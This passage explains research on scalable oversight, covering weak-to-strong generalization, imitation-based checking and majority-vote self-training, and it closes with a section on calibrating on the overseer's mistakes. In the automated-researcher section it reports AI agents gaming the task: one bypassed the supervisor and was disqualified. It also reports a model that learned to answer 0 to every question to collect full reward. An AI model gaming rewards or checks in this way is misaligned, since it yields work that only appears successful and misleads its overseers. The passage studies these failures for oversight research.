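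This method can teach Arthur a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to move at all. Going beyond Hugh's abilities requires giving Hugh AI help, as in iterated amplification. Producing demonstrations also takes a lot of work, and Hugh has to understand what Eva is looking for. Christiano notes that imitation can be harder than reaching the goal by other means.

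To reduce the work, Christiano suggests running the game only occasionally after training. The system pauses before Arthur's chosen action takes effect, and Hugh works out his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva then guesses which action is whose. This is the full form of checking by comparison, except that Hugh can study how Eva will judge, then pick an action he finds acceptable and that Arthur might plausibly have chosen. That reduces false rejections when several answers are right, but it doesn't help when Hugh is wrong about which actions are acceptable.

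### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied overseers that know less than the model they train. The team, at OpenAI, used small models in place of people. They trained a small model on true answers, had it answer new questions, and trained a larger model (the *student*) on its answers. They also trained the larger model on true answers to find its ceiling. Their main measure was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

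PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

Nearly all the students did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to 0 with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the two models were closer in size. On predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1. That task is the closest to what human overseers do when they rate a model's answers.

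Training rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, but the student can beat the supervisor only by disagreeing with it. Suppose there are 1,000 two-option questions and the supervisor is right on 700. These invented students show how agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions:

| Student | Agrees where supervisor is right | Agrees where supervisor is wrong | Total agreement | Student's accuracy |
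|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 700 | 300 | 100% | 70% |
| Copies most mistakes | 665 | 210 | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| Copies fewer mistakes | 665 | 120 | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Always right | 700 | 0 | 70% | 100% |

An overseer that ranked these students by agreement would put them in exactly the wrong order. When a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, that is a warning sign, because some of the matches must be on wrong answers. Burns and colleagues found this pattern in many of their ordinary training runs.

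When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training, even within the first pass through the training questions. On the language tasks, stopping training based on true answers gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) about 10 percentage points higher than stopping based on agreement with the supervisor, which is the only one of the two methods available to an overseer without true answers.

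Burns and colleagues got better results by also training the student to be confident in its own predictions, including those that contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the truth more often than they matched the answers it had trained on. But this method did slightly worse with smaller students, and no method they tried worked on every task.

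### Which mistakes the student inherits

Researchers disagree about why student models don't just copy their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier theory: the student can represent more than the supervisor, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which suggests that one model's errors are hard for another to learn.

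Burns and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for future models. Their students were not trained to predict the outputs of small models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including people's mistakes. Such a model could easily copy its human overseer's errors. The students' original training data may also have included similar tasks, which would make it easier to bring out the right answers.

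Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the more accurate supervisor can be the worse teacher. They study students whose predictions depend linearly on the training labels. In the simplest case, the student learns the part of the labels that it can represent and ignores the rest. Its average squared error is then

student's error = error after training on true labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

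Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 10 and supervisor B has a squared error of 4. If the student can represent only 1 of A's 10 but all of B's 4, then A's student inherits an error of 1 and B's student inherits an error of 4, even though B is the more accurate supervisor.

Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can show whether training will help. They construct two worlds in which the questions, the supervisors' answers and the students' answers are identical, and only the correct answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's answers raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Agreement is the same in both worlds, so it can't distinguish them. The exact formulas don't cover ordinary training of large neural networks, but unlabelled data would lack the same information there.

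### Later weak-to-strong results

*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a gap that persisted in earlier work between students trained on weak labels and students trained on true ones. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can cause training to fail completely when the new questions differ from the ones the supervisor learned from. An overseer faces that situation whenever it moves from questions it understands to harder ones.

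Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a much higher figure in April 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed and tested training methods for five days. The task was to predict which chatbot response people preferred, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two researchers who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods.

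One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the supervisor's answer as evidence to weigh rather than a standard to match. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each question, based on the supervisor's confidence and which answer the student leans toward under several wordings. It then combines both sources into a new label, trains the student on it, and repeats the estimate with the improved student.

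The agents' best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding results worse. When the team adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, within the range of chance.

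The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against true answers. The student trained only on the supervisor's labels, but the search for a training method used the answer key throughout, so the score of 0.97 doesn't mean that weak supervision alone is enough. An overseer whose questions have no answer key couldn't run that search on them, and would have to hope that a method found on other questions would work on its own.

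Some agents also avoided the problem. One found that the most common answer to a math question was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer without using the supervisor. The team disqualified the entry. Other researchers have deliberately built training methods on the same idea.

### The majority answer as the key

In *majority-vote training*, a model answers a question many times, and the training program rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that this will help as long as the vote is more accurate than the model's individual answers.

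*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can be wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a less likely answer. More samples help only with the second problem. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a majority vote over three samples is wrong 43% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples is wrong about 16% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, increasing the number of samples from three to 101 raises the error rate from 57% to about 84%.

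Rewards based on a majority vote can be right even when the majority answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were right but 92% of the rewards were. Most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly received no reward.

The 92% is less reassuring than it seems, because training can reinforce a mistake even when most rewards are right. Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Two answers share the same mistake, one is right, and the other seven are wrong in different ways. The two matching answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right. But training makes only the shared mistake more likely, and it makes the right answer less likely. Two of the nine wrong answers pass and the one right answer fails, so *J* (1 minus the two error rates) is about −0.22 on this question.

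*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding matches with the model's most likely answer drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. This can raise a model's average accuracy while eliminating correct answers that it sometimes gave. Suppose a model gets each of 60 questions right 60% of the time, and each of another 40 right 30% of the time while giving one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. If the probability of its most likely answer to each question rises to 100%, its average accuracy rises to 60%, but it never gets the other 40 questions right.

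In real training, unlike in this calculation, learning on one question also changes answers to others. Still, Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a similar pattern. Across three models, the models lost the right answer to 21.6% of problems after training and gained it on only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

### Gains and collapses

Gupta and Joshi report that majority-vote training on the test questions, without their answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) compared methods on seven models and five benchmarks. Majority voting improved the untrained models by 20.4 points on average, and the paper's own reward, which also depends on how similar the reasoning is and how confident the model was, improved them by 21.7.

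Part of the AIME gain may come from the model having already seen the problems, a concern Gupta and Joshi raise about all of this model's results on that test. The gains also come mostly from short training on small sets of questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training succeeded at first and then collapsed, but that small datasets prevented the collapse. On larger training sets, according to Gupta and Joshi's account of the same work, every reward from the model itself eventually failed, and even the most stable set-ups lasted only about 1,000 steps. With one majority-vote reward, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

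*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, the model worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams, and then answered 0. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. That agreement carries no information about the question, because the model has learned to give the same answer every time.

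*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models. Its method, which rephrases each question and uses agreement across the two versions, stayed stable where plain voting declined. But rephrasing can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

It remains unclear when majority-vote training is safe, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that even wrong majority answers can improve a model's reasoning, so training on a wrong reference for one question may still help the model on others. But developers can't tell from the reward or the level of agreement when the training has stopped helping.

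### Adding direct checks

All three proposals allow direct checks. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, the team has to find the distance between two points in a network. When a copy of the model suggests the next point on the route, the team tests whether a line leads there. If no line does, the team returns a question mark instead of an answer. This check catches impossible steps but not valid steps in the wrong direction.

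Direct checks have also improved majority voting. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of it. On average over nine benchmarks, this matched training on true answers for three models, with scores of 35.40 and 35.56 in one case. A program must first translate the question and answer into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the proof may not apply to the original question. About 15% of the answers the whole procedure accepted were wrong (a precision of 84.5%).

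Even a poor check can help if it doesn't decide the answer on its own. In another study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a software tool approved were right. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the tool to throw answers out made results worse, probably because it discarded too many correct ones.

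### Using several references

Several overseers can supply answers that one would miss. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined weak supervisors' outputs token by token as they generated answers, and training on the combined answers produced a better student. The benefit depends on the overseers making different mistakes, as it does when models vote.

Deciding how much to trust each supervisor is harder. Weighting them by accuracy can go wrong, because Li and Cai's student would learn more from supervisor A than from B, even though A is less accurate. Comparing the supervisors with one another shows how their errors differ but can't reveal an error they all share. If every supervisor's estimate is 3 too high, the differences between them are the same as if all were unbiased.

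Several references would also help Christiano's robot if one came from a person who stacked slowly. More recordings of the quick person would not help, because they would show only quick successes and failures.

### Calibrating on the overseer's mistakes

An overseer can measure how reliable a match is by collecting questions it got wrong but now knows the answers to, and counting how often the model gives the same wrong answer. In the earlier table, two students agreed with the supervisor on the same 665 correct answers. A match was right 76% of the time for the student that copied 210 mistakes (665 of 875) and 85% of the time for the one that copied 120 (665 of 785). This difference doesn't show up on questions that the supervisor answered correctly.

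A fairly small sample is useful. If the model repeats 40 of 100 known mistakes, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. With the same supervisor, a matching answer would then be right about 82% to 88% of the time. The questions have to stay out of training, or the model may learn their answers without becoming less likely to copy other mistakes.

Li and Cai's results also suggest that calibration can be practical, because in their setting the number of true labels needed to choose how to weight the supervisors depends on the number of supervisors, not the size of the student. Which questions get true labels can matter too. In a majority-vote experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

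Undiscovered mistakes are the hardest to collect. Researchers can get around this by using a deliberately weak overseer on questions that experts can answer. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models, to check whether human mistakes affect a student model in the same way as a small model's mistakes do.
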